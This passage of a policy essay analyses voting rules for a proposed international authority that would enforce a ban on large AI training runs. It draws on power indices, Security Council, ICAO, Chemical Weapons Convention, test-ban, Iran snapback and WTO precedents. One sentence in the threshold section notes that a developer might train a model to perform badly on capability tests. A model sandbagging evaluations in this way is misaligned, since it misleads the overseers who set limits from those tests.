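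A second count gives opponents another way to block a motion. The founders' test in Forethought's project lets four small founders block major decisions but leaves the American veto intact. By contrast, the EU's exception makes blocking harder by requiring a minimum number of opponents, so a large member with only one or two allies cannot stop a motion. This would be more useful for non-compliance findings than another majority. An AI authority could require a two-thirds vote for a finding but let opponents block it only if they included at least four countries and held more than a third of the votes.

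### Measuring power with the Shapley-Shubik index

The blocking test identifies vetoes but shows little about members without one. In the three-member council, B has ten percentage points more of the vote than C, yet neither can block or pass anything alone under the two-thirds rule. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised an index in 1954 to measure each member's influence.

The index is based on an imagined vote in which the members vote yes one after another, in a random order. The member whose vote gives the motion enough votes to pass is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal. The members' indices add up to 100 percent.

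Three members can vote in six orders. Under the two-thirds rule, the second voter is pivotal in the two orders where A votes first, and A is pivotal in the other four. A therefore has four-sixths of the power, and B and C have one-sixth each, although B has far more votes than C. At 85 percent, A and B have half of the power each and C has none, because A and B are both necessary and together they are enough.

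A Security Council resolution needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. An elected member can be pivotal only if it votes ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members. If it votes earlier, there are still too few votes to pass the resolution, and if it votes later, either the resolution has already passed or a permanent member's vote is still missing.

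The chance of voting ninth among fifteen members is 1/15. There are 3,003 ways to choose which eight of the other fourteen members vote earlier. Only 84 of them contain all five permanent members, because there are 84 ways to choose the three elected members who join them. An elected member's index is therefore:

1/15 × 84/3,003 ≈ 0.19 percent

The ten elected members have about 1.9 percent between them. The permanent members share the other 98.1 percent, or 19.6 percent each. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) gives the same figures.

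| Council | Rule | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| Three members with 60, 25 and 15 percent | More than half | A 100%, B 0%, C 0% |
| The same three members | At least two-thirds | A 66.7%, B 16.7%, C 16.7% |
| The same three members | At least 85 percent | A 50%, B 50%, C 0% |
| UN Security Council | Nine votes, including all five permanent members | 19.6% for each permanent member, 0.19% for each elected one |
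| Fifteen equal members | Eight votes | 6.7% each |
| Two members | Consensus | 50% each |

The last two rows match the councils in the two MIRI-style drafts. A country such as Brazil would have 6.7 percent of the voting power while it held a seat on the council of fifteen, about 36 times as much as an elected member of the Security Council. It would have no voting power in the council of two.

Other indices give very different results for the Security Council. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) finds that a permanent member has about 100 times as much power as an elected member on the Shapley-Shubik index, 10 times as much on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times as much on the Deegan-Packel index.

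The Banzhaf index counts the combinations of other members' votes in which a given member's vote decides the result, ignoring the order of voting. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) applies this method to the Security Council. An elected member's vote is decisive in 84 combinations. A permanent member's vote is decisive whenever the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes, which can happen in 848 combinations, about ten times as many.

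The Deegan-Packel index counts only winning coalitions that would lose if any member left, and it divides credit equally among the members of each. On the Security Council, each such coalition has the five permanent members and four elected ones. A permanent member belongs to all of these coalitions and an elected member to 40 percent of them, so a permanent member's score is 2.5 times an elected member's.

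The best index depends on how governments behave. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) says the Banzhaf index suits members who decide independently, while the Shapley-Shubik index suits members whose views tend to move together. It chooses the Shapley-Shubik index for the EU, arguing that support from some countries makes support from others more likely. That link is less plausible for the United States and China. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) sees no reason for the Shapley-Shubik index to give the pivotal voter all the credit. It adds that Shapley and Shubik themselves called the voting order "just a convenient conceptual device".

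Drafters shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 100 to 1 and 2.5 to 1. Permanent members are more powerful by all three indices, but none of the indices can predict how often a government will get the outcome it wants.

### What the index leaves out

The index ignores the subject of the vote, which is its most serious omission for an AI authority. It assumes that a member is equally likely to vote at any point in the order, but a country accused of secretly training a superintelligence is nearly certain to vote no. If the United States is the accused, the Security Council can't pass a binding penalty, and the other fourteen members' influence over the result falls to zero. China's influence also falls to zero in the council of two, but in the council of fifteen the accusers can still win.

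The index also doesn't measure how easily a council can act. Fifteen equal members each have 6.7 percent of the power under a simple majority, and the same share under a unanimity rule, which gives every member a veto. Each member of the council of two has 50 percent of the power, but acting alone could only block decisions.

Alliances also change the results. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* recalculates the index after excluding coalitions that are unlikely to form. In the House of Representatives of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where many parties refuse to work together, this shifts the distribution of power considerably. An AI authority might have similar divisions. If Russia would never vote against China, and Britain never against the United States, a calculation that treats all coalitions as equally likely will overestimate the chance of convicting either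 great power.

The index covers only the formal vote. In the book's draft, the United States and the smallest elected member have the same 6.7 percent, but the United States can offer other governments chips, trade or military protection in return for their support. The index also leaves out hidden vetoes, such as the right to reject inspectors.

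## Rotating seats and excluding the accused from the vote

Even if every council member has one vote and none has a veto, an accused government can avoid a finding against it if it has enough allies on the council. A treaty can make those allies less useful by rotating the seats, so that the same governments don't judge every case. It can also require recusal, which bars the accused government from voting on its own conduct.

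### What rotation can and can't do

In the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, five of the ten elected council seats come up for election each year. An accused government with the seven supporters it needs to block an inspection could lose up to five of them at the next election. Protecting a long-running project would therefore take constant diplomacy. Rotation is much less effective against a single secret training run, which may end before any seat changes hands.

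Rotation also lets more countries take part in decisions. Ten seats with two-year terms can go to as many as 50 different countries in a decade. Governments that have served, or expect to, may be more willing to accept decisions they dislike.

Rotating seats can't remove a veto held by a permanent seat. In July 2023 all ten elected members of the UN Security Council supported a draft resolution on aid to Syria, but Russia vetoed it. According to Security Council Report, Ecuador complained that such a veto defies the wider UN membership, which elects the ten to act on its behalf. A year earlier, Denmark had suggested that pressure from the elected members helped to save the same aid operation after another Russian veto, but continuing the operation still required Russia's consent.

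Short terms make it harder for rotating members to build expertise. A delegate might spend a year learning how inspectors tell a training run from ordinary use of a model, and then leave a year later. Countries with permanent seats would have staff who remembered earlier cases, and newcomers might come to rely on them. Longer terms would help, as would allowing immediate re-election, which the UN Charter forbids for elected members of the Security Council.

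Elections can also offer less choice than they appear to. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) explains that a candidate for the Council needs its regional group's nomination and then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. If a group nominates only as many countries as it has seats, the group in effect chooses the winners, and a great power has fewer governments to persuade than in the full Assembly. An AI treaty could require each region to nominate more candidates than it has seats.

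### Paying and punishing temporary members

Kuziemko and Werker tested whether the United States pays for the votes of elected Security Council members. They compared American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001 in the years when each country was on the Council and the years when it wasn't, allowing for regional trends and worldwide changes from year to year. Aid was 59 percent higher when a country had a seat, or roughly $16 million a year on the sample's average of about $26 million. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from no increase to about 150 percent. Aid from the UN itself rose by 8 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

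The timing of the extra aid is more convincing evidence than its average size. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Council. Members received no extra American aid in the third of years with the fewest mentions, and nearly 170 percent more in the third with the most. Countries campaign for seats years ahead, so they can hardly arrange to serve during a crisis. The extra aid also began in the year of the election and mostly disappeared after the term ended. If a seat merely drew attention to a country's poverty, the aid should have lasted longer.

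The size of the effect depends on the method. In a 2004 version of the paper, American economic aid rose by 77 percent in a typical important year. But later research has mostly supported the finding. *Foreign aid funnel?* reanalyzed a related study by shuffling the dates of countries' terms to create invented histories, and found that the real history largely stood out from them.

*Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) examined how members voted, which Kuziemko and Werker had not done, using 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. Temporary members received more money only when they supported American positions. Friendly countries tended to get it directly from the United States, and less friendly ones through the IMF and the World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice. For example, American aid to Bangladesh fell in 1979, while it was on the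 Council, but its IMF loans rose from nothing to $85 million. This doesn't prove that the money changed any votes, since the United States may have rewarded governments that already agreed with it. It has also punished opponents, cutting aid to Yemen after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

Votes in an AI authority would probably attract bigger bribes than most Council votes, because a government close to superintelligence would have far more at stake. Votes on inspections are especially vulnerable to bribery under the book's draft, which counts an abstention as a vote against, because a bribed government could abstain and claim it was being cautious. A secret ballot would stop the buyer from checking how the bribed government voted, but it would also hide that vote from everyone else.

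### Taking the great powers off the council

A treaty could rotate every seat, including those of the United States and China. If 150 countries took equal turns in fifteen seats, each would serve two years in every twenty. A milder version might reserve five seats for the ten countries with the most computing power, each serving half the time.

The United States would fear years when China had a council seat and it did not, and would expect China to save its accusations for those years. China would have the same fear about the United States. It might also expect American allies to hold several seats at any time, giving the United States influence on the council even when it had no seat.

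Observer rights would address some of this. An observer could attend meetings, read the evidence, question the inspectors and speak, but not vote. In a council of fifteen equal members, one vote decides the result only when the other fourteen split seven to seven. Much of a seat's value therefore comes from access to information and the chance to bargain, and an observer would keep most of both. It would still lose its vote in close cases and any turn to chair the council and control its agenda. Having the two countries join and leave the council together would more directly address the fear of a rival's unmatched influence.

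Great powers sometimes lose elections for seats on such councils. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, elects all 36 members of its council. In 2022, Russia needed 86 votes to keep its seat and got 80, according to FlightGlobal. Russia's aviation regulator called the result "political and temporary", and Russia stayed in the organization. It failed again in September 2025, with 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*. So a great power may accept losing a seat, but Russia didn't agree in advance to take turns, and an ICAO seat matters less than one on a body that could shut down a country's largest AI projects.

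### Recusal in practice

ICAO also has one of the clearest recusal rules. Article 84 of its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, lets the council decide disagreements between states but bars any council member from voting on a dispute "to which it is a party". Unlike the abstention clause in the UN Charter, this rule makes no exception for decisions with serious consequences.

In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council over Flight MH17, which was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. In May 2025, in its first ruling on the merits of any dispute, the council found their claims "well founded in fact and in law". The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) reports that a large majority supported the ruling. Russia had already lost its seat and had no vote to give up, so the case is weaker evidence for recusal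 than it seems. The recusal rule applied instead to Australia, which had brought the case and held a seat. Alshamsi and Sipos find that states have seldom used the dispute procedure in 80 years, so few members have ever had to obey the rule.

The usual way to avoid recusal is to deny being a party to a dispute, as members of the Security Council have done. Article 84 may allow the same tactic. States can bring any "disagreement" to the ICAO council, but members are barred from voting only on a "dispute" to which they are a party. Berman (2020), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Berman*, written for a case at the International Court of Justice, points out that not every disagreement is a dispute. An accused member could therefore accept that a disagreement exists, deny that it is a dispute, and go on voting.

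Governments also seem more supportive of recusal when it would not take away their own vote. At a Security Council debate in November 2025, nine countries without Council seats called on members to obey the Charter's abstention clause, but no Council member did so in its own name.

An AI treaty could avoid the argument by tying recusal to the complaint. The book's draft already calls the government named in a complaint the "Requested Party". A treaty could suspend that government's vote on the matter from the day the complaint arrives until the case closes. An accuser might then name several opponents to stop them from voting. This wouldn't help the accuser if a motion always needed eight votes, because suspending an opponent's vote doesn't add a vote in favor. But if a majority of the remaining members were enough, the director-general would need the power to dismiss groundless complaints.

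Recusal won't persuade the losing state that the process was fair. Russia called the ICAO council's MH17 ruling a "pre-arranged decision", according to Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*. It appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, arguing among other things that the Chicago Convention doesn't apply during armed conflict, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Under Article 86 of the convention, such an appeal suspends the council's decision until the court rules. An AI authority would instead need its decisions to stay in force during an appeal, so that training remains stopped. It would also need to be much faster than ICAO, which took more than three years to reach its finding.

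### Who is left to judge

In a council of two governments, recusing the accused would leave the accuser as the only judge, and if both stood aside, nobody would be left to vote.

A council of fifteen can still function with a few members excluded from a vote, but the effect of excluding them depends on whether a motion still needs eight votes or only a majority of the remaining members.

| Excluded from the vote | Members left | Fewest who can block if a motion needs eight votes | Fewest who can block if it needs a majority of those left |
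|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 8, including the accused | 8, including the accused |
| The accused | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| The accused and the accuser | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Both of them and two allies of each | 9 | 2 | 5 |

Excluding only the accused doesn't change the count, but it may make the vote look fairer, and it keeps the accused from trading its vote on one motion for help on another. Excluding the accuser too, as Article 84 does, helps the accused if eight votes are still required, because it removes a guaranteed vote in favor.

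There is a reasonable case for excluding the accused's allies too. Russia used its veto to protect Syria, a friendly government, and a rule that recused only the parties to a dispute might not have stopped it. But a treaty would have to define an ally, and a test based on formal alliances would be so lopsided that the United States would be right to reject it. Britain and France are in NATO with the United States, so only China and Russia among the five permanent members could vote in an American case. China's only formal defense treaty is with North Korea, so the other four could all vote in a Chinese case.

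A fairer rule would let the accuser and the accused each strike two members from the case, as lawyers strike jurors in some courts. Nine members would remain, as in the last row of the table. The book's draft would need a lower quorum, since it currently requires ten members.

### Neutral members chosen by both powers

Suppose the United States and China add three jointly chosen neutral countries to their two-member council, and a motion needs three of the five votes. If China accuses the United States, China votes yes and the United States votes no, so China needs two of the neutrals. It still needs two if the United States is excluded from the vote. If both powers stood aside, two of the three neutrals would also decide the case. Recusal therefore hardly matters in this design, and the outcome depends almost entirely on who the neutrals are.

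With a single neutral member, both powers would aim all their offers and threats at one government. Three neutral members would be harder to capture, but if both powers must approve each one, either can paralyze the council by refusing every candidate. The United States similarly blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which left it unable to hear cases from December 2019.

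Article 85 of the Chicago Convention keeps such refusals from blocking arbitration when the two sides can't agree on a tribunal. Each side names an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators choose an umpire. If a side names nobody within three months, the president of ICAO's council picks someone from a standing list, and does the same if the arbitrators can't agree on an umpire within 30 days. Those deadlines add up to about four months, long enough for a large illegal training run to finish. An AI authority should therefore fill its neutral seats before any accusation, and keep each member in office until a successor arrives.

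A country that both powers find acceptable may also avoid offending either, so it might abstain when the council needs its vote. The treaty could require neutral members to vote yes or no, but it couldn't make them willing to vote against either power.

### A panel of experts

Alternatively, independent experts could make the finding and governments could decide what to do about it. Experts can use power records, chip logs and measurements to investigate factual questions, such as whether a data center performed more than 10^24 operations. But governments are unlikely to let engineers decide whether a military strike on that data center was proportionate, which is a political and legal judgment.

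Diplomats are not naturally suited to acting as judges. Berman attributes some of the difficulties with Article 84 to the nature and composition of ICAO's council, which consists of governments. Experts may also accept being outvoted more easily than diplomats do. Forethought's survey of international organizations gives this as one reason the technical unions of the nineteenth century could adopt majority voting while diplomats still insisted on unanimity.

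Experts could still be biased by their nationality or career. The notes to the book's draft cite David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI lab, who estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. More people have the skills to check a training run, but many of these possible judges will have worked for the companies under suspicion or hope to.

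Drawing the panel by lot after each accusation would make it harder to corrupt. Suppose the authority keeps a list of 30 experts and draws five, any three of whom can make or reject a finding. A government that had secretly won over six of the 30 would have about a 4 percent chance of controlling the panel, and it would need 15 for an even chance. With a permanent panel of five, it would need to win over only three people.

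The panel's finding would have to stand without the council's approval, because otherwise the accused could seek votes there to block it. To make this easier to accept, the treaty could let the United States and China each attach a nonvoting expert to the panel, who could see all the evidence and publish a dissent. The panel would still depend on what the inspectors could see. If a government kept them out by rejecting every proposed inspector, the panel should be free to count that as evidence against the government.

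## Automatic triggers: acting unless members vote to stop

When an expert panel's findings stand without a council vote, the accused has no vote to block at that stage. A treaty can extend this idea to inspections and penalties with an automatic trigger, a rule that a specified event leads to an inspection or penalty unless members vote to stop it. To avoid the inspection or penalty, the accused then has to win a vote to stop it, rather than just keep its accuser from winning a vote to approve it.

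### How the veto changes sides

Under a consensus rule, one opponent can stop a measure, whereas if the measure goes ahead unless everyone agrees to stop it, one supporter can prevent it from being stopped. The difference is greatest in the council of two that Scher and colleagues propose. As their draft stands, the United States can refuse a Chinese request to inspect an American data center. If the inspection went ahead unless both governments voted to cancel it, China alone could prevent the cancellation.

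Most reversed rules are less extreme. If a council has n members and needs k votes to stop a measure, any n − k + 1 members can ensure it goes ahead by not voting to stop it. For example, if stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of a fifteen-member council, twelve members must vote against it, so any four can ensure it goes ahead.

| Rule for a council of fifteen | Fewest members who can prevent an inspection | Fewest who can make sure it happens |
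|---|---|---|
| Needs consensus to go ahead | 1 | 15 |
| Needs a majority to go ahead | 8 | 8 |
| Goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it | 8 | 8 |
| Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | 12 | 4 |
| Goes ahead unless all vote to stop it | 15 | 1 |

The two majority rules require the same number of votes, but abstentions have opposite effects under them. Eight abstentions defeat a request that needs a majority to go ahead, but allow it to go ahead if a majority is needed to stop it. Similarly, a boycott by six members denies the book's council a quorum, which blocks an inspection under the present rule but would make it impossible to stop one under a reversed rule.

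Under the three-quarters rule, the United States would need eleven other members to vote openly to keep inspectors out of a suspected site, rather than seven to withhold their support.

### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention already uses this kind of rule for challenge inspections. Its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member request one anywhere in another member's territory. The executive council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The council's discussions cannot delay the inspectors, and the host may get as little as 12 hours' notice of their arrival.

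The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accusing nor the accused government may take part in the decision. If both have seats, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can save the inspection by not voting to stop it. Excluding the two governments makes the inspection harder to stop, because the number of votes required stays at 31.

The convention also avoids the hidden veto over inspectors that both detailed AI drafts contain. The director-general chooses the team. Under the convention's Verification Annex, a member has 30 days to reject anyone on the list of inspectors, and silence counts as acceptance. Once a member receives notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the team.

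Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on this procedure, but neither their draft nor the book's includes the rule that an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. Restoring that rule may be the simplest change to either text.

The steps after the inspection are much less automatic. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that the council's other decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. Fourteen members could therefore block a finding even if they couldn't keep the inspectors out. Trapp, who advised the negotiators, also says the text is vague about who decides whether a member state has broken the convention. Some negotiators wanted each government to judge for itself, while others expected the council to decide.

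### Why members haven't requested challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. By 2021 no member had requested a challenge inspection, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, discusses requesting one after a 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people, and describes such a request in the subtitle as "uncharted territory".

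The voting rule favors the accuser so heavily that it can't be the main reason nobody has used the procedure. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence to support its request. If the accused has moved the evidence, the inspectors will find nothing and the accused will look innocent. The accused may also respond with a request of its own. And because there is no precedent, even a routine request would look like a serious escalation.

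Governments also have gentler options. Trapp describes informal clarifications, technical assistance and council decisions that set targets for returning to compliance. By November 2026, some members had asked for explanations of reports of a secret chlorine stockpile in Sudan, and the OPCW, which enforces the convention, had offered technical help, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), an article from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency.

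The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations without anyone having to carry it out, but it's hard to tell. A threat that nobody ever carries out probably loses credibility. An AI authority could reduce this problem by allowing inspections without an accusation. Scher and colleagues note that the START I treaty on nuclear weapons led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later its successor states, had quotas for many of these visits and didn't have to allege a violation to use them. An AI treaty could let the United States and China each inspect ten sites of their choice in the other's territory every year without giving a reason.

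### The test-ban compromise

Negotiators of the nuclear test-ban treaty argued over whether to copy the chemical weapons rule. *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty that sets out the American position, calls this the "red-light, green-light" dispute. Under the red-light plan, an inspection would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. The green-light plan would require the council's approval first, and some governments wanted that to take a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes in a council of 51.

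The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) requires 30 of the council's 51 members to approve an inspection within 96 hours of a request, so any 22 can block it by not supporting it. Once the council approves an inspection, the inspectors must report within 25 days, and their work continues unless a majority of the council, 26 members, votes within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for samples and extending the inspection beyond 60 days each need a separate majority vote. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless 34 members vote to continue it.

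This makes some sense for a suspected nuclear test, because the treaty's worldwide network of sensors can supply evidence before anyone visits. An AI authority would often have less evidence beforehand. It might do better to reverse the order, with an automatic short visit followed by a vote on anything longer or more intrusive. Inspectors could then check the chips and logs before the host had time to replace them, and the council would have evidence when it decided whether to let inspectors see more. A short visit would also expose fewer military secrets.

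The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so no council has had to cast these votes. The treaty's compromise shows what governments were willing to sign, but there is no record of how well it works.

### Snapback and the sanctions on Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from UN sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed new ones. Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted unanimously that month, avoided the risk of a veto with a procedure that diplomats call snapback.

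Any party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If none passed, the old sanctions returned. The resolution needed nine votes and no veto, so the United States, Britain or France could each bring the sanctions back alone by vetoing it. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this, because restoring the sanctions did not require a resolution.

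In August 2020, the United States tried to use the procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran, although it had left the nuclear deal in 2018. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. The United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but almost every other government continued to treat them as lifted.

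The snapback power was due to expire on 18 October 2025. On 28 August, eleven weeks after the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September the Council voted on continuing the sanctions relief. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favor, nine members voted against, and two abstained. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same count. Both proposals received only four of the nine votes they needed, so they would have failed even without the Western vetoes.

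The sanctions returned on 27 September, including an arms embargo and bans on uranium enrichment and on work on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The European Union restored its own sanctions within days. Russia and China refused to recognize the restored sanctions. They argued that the three European governments' notice was invalid because those governments had broken the deal themselves and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. In October, Russia and China joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired.

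The dispute continued in September 2026, when Russia and China vetoed the proposal for a panel of experts to monitor the restored sanctions. Snapback had brought back the old rules without a vote, but the panel needed a new resolution. This is another reason to give an AI authority's inspectors a permanent mandate.

Snapback worked legally as its designers intended, since two great powers opposed the sanctions but couldn't stop them from returning. It did much less to change Iran's behavior. Inspectors remained shut out of the bombed nuclear sites, although the earlier attacks make it hard to know how much the sanctions contributed to that.

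### How WTO rulings became automatic, and how they stopped

Before 1995, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every government agreed, so the loser could block it. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), founded that year, a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, including the government that won. The same rule applies to permission to retaliate against a loser that doesn't comply. Members have never rejected a ruling under this procedure.

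Because a panel's mistake would now be binding, governments also created an appeals body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. Appointing a judge still required consensus. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and missing deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. By December 2019 only one judge remained.

A government that loses a WTO case can still appeal, and under the WTO's rules the ruling can't take effect until the appeal is over. Because there are no judges to hear appeals, the loser can block a ruling indefinitely by filing one, and so has regained the veto that the 1995 reform took away. Indonesia filed such an appeal in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel exports, and the United States has done the same in cases about its tariffs. The European Union, China and other members have since agreed to use arbitration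 for appeals among themselves, but the agreement doesn't bind the United States.

Other members supported some of the American complaints, which might have been easier to settle if the rulings hadn't been automatic. When nobody can block a decision, governments have more reason to fight over who makes it. An AI treaty with automatic rulings therefore needs equally strong rules for appointments and appeals.

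### Defaults in the AI drafts

The two detailed AI drafts already contain several defaults. Some favor the ban, and others favor whoever wants to train a model.

An emergency cut in a training threshold lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so a government that wanted to carry out a run above the new limit might only have to wait a month. The director-general could perhaps reissue the order on the thirty-first day, since neither text clearly forbids it, but governments might see that as an abuse. It would be safer for the cut to stay in force unless the council voted to cancel it.

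The book's draft also treats silence as approval. If a member reports a planned run in the supervised range and the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may begin. The authority can extend the deadline any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time, and a member can appeal against excessive delays. This protects developers from a slow bureaucracy, but if the authority is short of staff or its notice doesn't arrive, a run could start without anyone having examined it. Scher and colleagues instead require written approval for a supervised run.

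In the book's draft, an amendment recommended by the council passes unless a member rejects it within 90 days. A government that is too busy to reply therefore doesn't block the amendment, but every member keeps its veto.

The strictest default in the book's draft concerns chips. If the authority concludes that its methods can't show whether the chips in a facility are doing forbidden work, the owner must turn them off. Chip factories that the authority can't monitor must also stop making AI chips. Neither rule requires a council vote. The draft doesn't make clear which part of the authority reaches these conclusions, and an accused government would surely raise the question.

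### A trigger for an AI ban

A treaty could combine the better parts of these examples in a procedure like this:

1. A member files a complaint with evidence, or the monitoring equipment at a declared data center stops working for more than a day. Either event starts an inspection.
2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes twelve of its fifteen votes. The accuser and the accused don't vote.
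3. The director-general picks a team from a list that members have already accepted, and the host must admit it within the next 24 hours.
4. If the host refuses, or if an expert panel finds that an illegal run took place, the site must shut down and the authority stops approving chip deliveries to that country.
5. These measures end when the panel confirms that the country is complying.

For the suspected American data center, the United States would need twelve of the other thirteen members to vote against the inspection. If it didn't get those votes, China's suspicions would lead to an inspection within 36 hours. By then, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could have finished a run just over the limit, but a run a hundred times larger would be little more than 1 percent complete.

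The fourth step wouldn't need a new sanctions vote. Under the book's draft, members need the authority's authorization to sell AI chips, and sales between members have a "presumption of approval". The trigger would withdraw that presumption from a country in violation. It would exclude military action, because a war started by a false alarm can't be undone.

The last step guards against a minority using a reversed vote to prolong a penalty indefinitely. If twelve members had to agree to lift a penalty, four could keep it in place, even against a country that had returned to compliance. The restored sanctions on Iran have this defect because they have no end date and any permanent member can veto a resolution to lift them. Penalties could instead expire after six months unless a majority renews them.

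### Who certifies the event

The Iranian case shows that an automatic trigger depends heavily on members agreeing that the triggering event has happened. In 2020 nearly everyone denied that the United States had the right to use snapback, and in practice the sanctions did not return. In 2025 most of the Council accepted the European notice, but Russia and China still used doubts about its validity to justify ignoring the result. Resolution 2231 had not given anyone the job of deciding whether a notice was valid.

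A complaint can trigger an inspection automatically, because the only fact to establish is that a member filed it. For a penalty, someone has to establish that a violation occurred. *Article IV* of the test-ban treaty bars its technical staff from stating any conclusion about whether a member has complied with its basic obligations. The chemical weapons inspectors report facts and leave the judgment to the council. If an AI authority's experts could trigger penalties, they would have more power than either treaty gives its staff, so governments would scrutinize every appointment. But if the council had to certify the violation, the accused could seek votes to block certification, and the penalty would no longer be automatic.

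### False alarms

Even rare false alarms can cause a great deal of trouble when the authority monitors many sites. If it monitored 1,000 data centers, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on any day, it would get about one a day. If every alarm shut down a data center, companies and governments would soon demand an end to the system.

Requiring two different sensors to agree would reduce false alarms. If each had the same error rate and they failed independently, the authority could expect a false alarm about once every three years. But a power cut or a flood might disable both at once, so false alarms would be more frequent than that. The sensible response to an alarm is a visit, with penalties only after people have looked at the evidence.

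Governments could also raise false alarms on purpose. Under the test-ban treaty, a member that makes a frivolous or abusive inspection request may have to pay for the preparations, and may temporarily lose the right to request inspections or sit on the council. Such penalties might also deter honest accusers, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already seem too reluctant to request inspections. An AI treaty should probably punish only accusers that knew their evidence was false.

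### Thresholds that go out of date

A trigger fixed at 10^24 FLOP will miss increasingly dangerous models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that estimate is right, the treaty could keep pace by dividing the threshold by three each year unless the council voted not to. The threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 3.7 × 10^22 after three.

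A schedule of this kind would set the wrong limits if progress were faster or slower than expected. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, the effective computation used to train a model at the legal limit would double annually, reaching eight times its original level after three years. The schedule would also become harder to enforce as the limits fell. After a little over four years, the ban would apply from 10^22 FLOP, where supervision now begins. If the supervision threshold fell by the same proportion, it would reach 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a little over a day, and the authority would have to supervise work that individuals could do at home.

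Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest a more flexible approach in which an expert panel would regularly revise the threshold, using broad tests of what models can do. When a model matched the previous best result with less computation, the threshold would come down. They point out that the European Commission can already update the computing thresholds in the EU's AI law without a full vote of the parliament.

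Under a ban, the evidence would have to come from the smaller runs that remained legal. If a supervised run of 10^23 FLOP produced a model as capable as older ones trained with 10^24, the threshold could fall tenfold. But a developer that knew this might train its model to do badly on the tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are imprecise and recommend a large safety margin. A reversed vote would suit such adjustments well. The panel's new threshold would take effect unless three-quarters of the council rejected it.

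### Cutting off money and staff

A government without the votes to stop an inspection may still be able to stop it by withholding its dues. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues. Its director-general told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The OPCW might also have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. There is no sign that the United States withheld the money to prevent an inspection, but the shortfall affects inspectors in much the same way.

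Scher and colleagues' authority would be even more exposed to a loss of funding. Only council members, at first the United States and China, would pay for it, and both must agree on the budget and on each government's share. Either could leave it without money by rejecting the budget or not paying. The book's draft spreads the cost among all members, so losing one member's contribution would do less damage. But the draft also approves a training run if the authority doesn't respond by the deadline. This could reward a government for not paying, because an understaffed authority would miss more deadlines.

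A treaty could require members to pay two years in advance and keep last year's budget in force until they agree on a new one. The authority would then have time to find other money if a large member stopped paying. If the authority doesn't answer a developer's request to train a model, the request should count as refused, so that cutting the authority's funds would delay training instead of permitting it.

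### Governments that ignore the result

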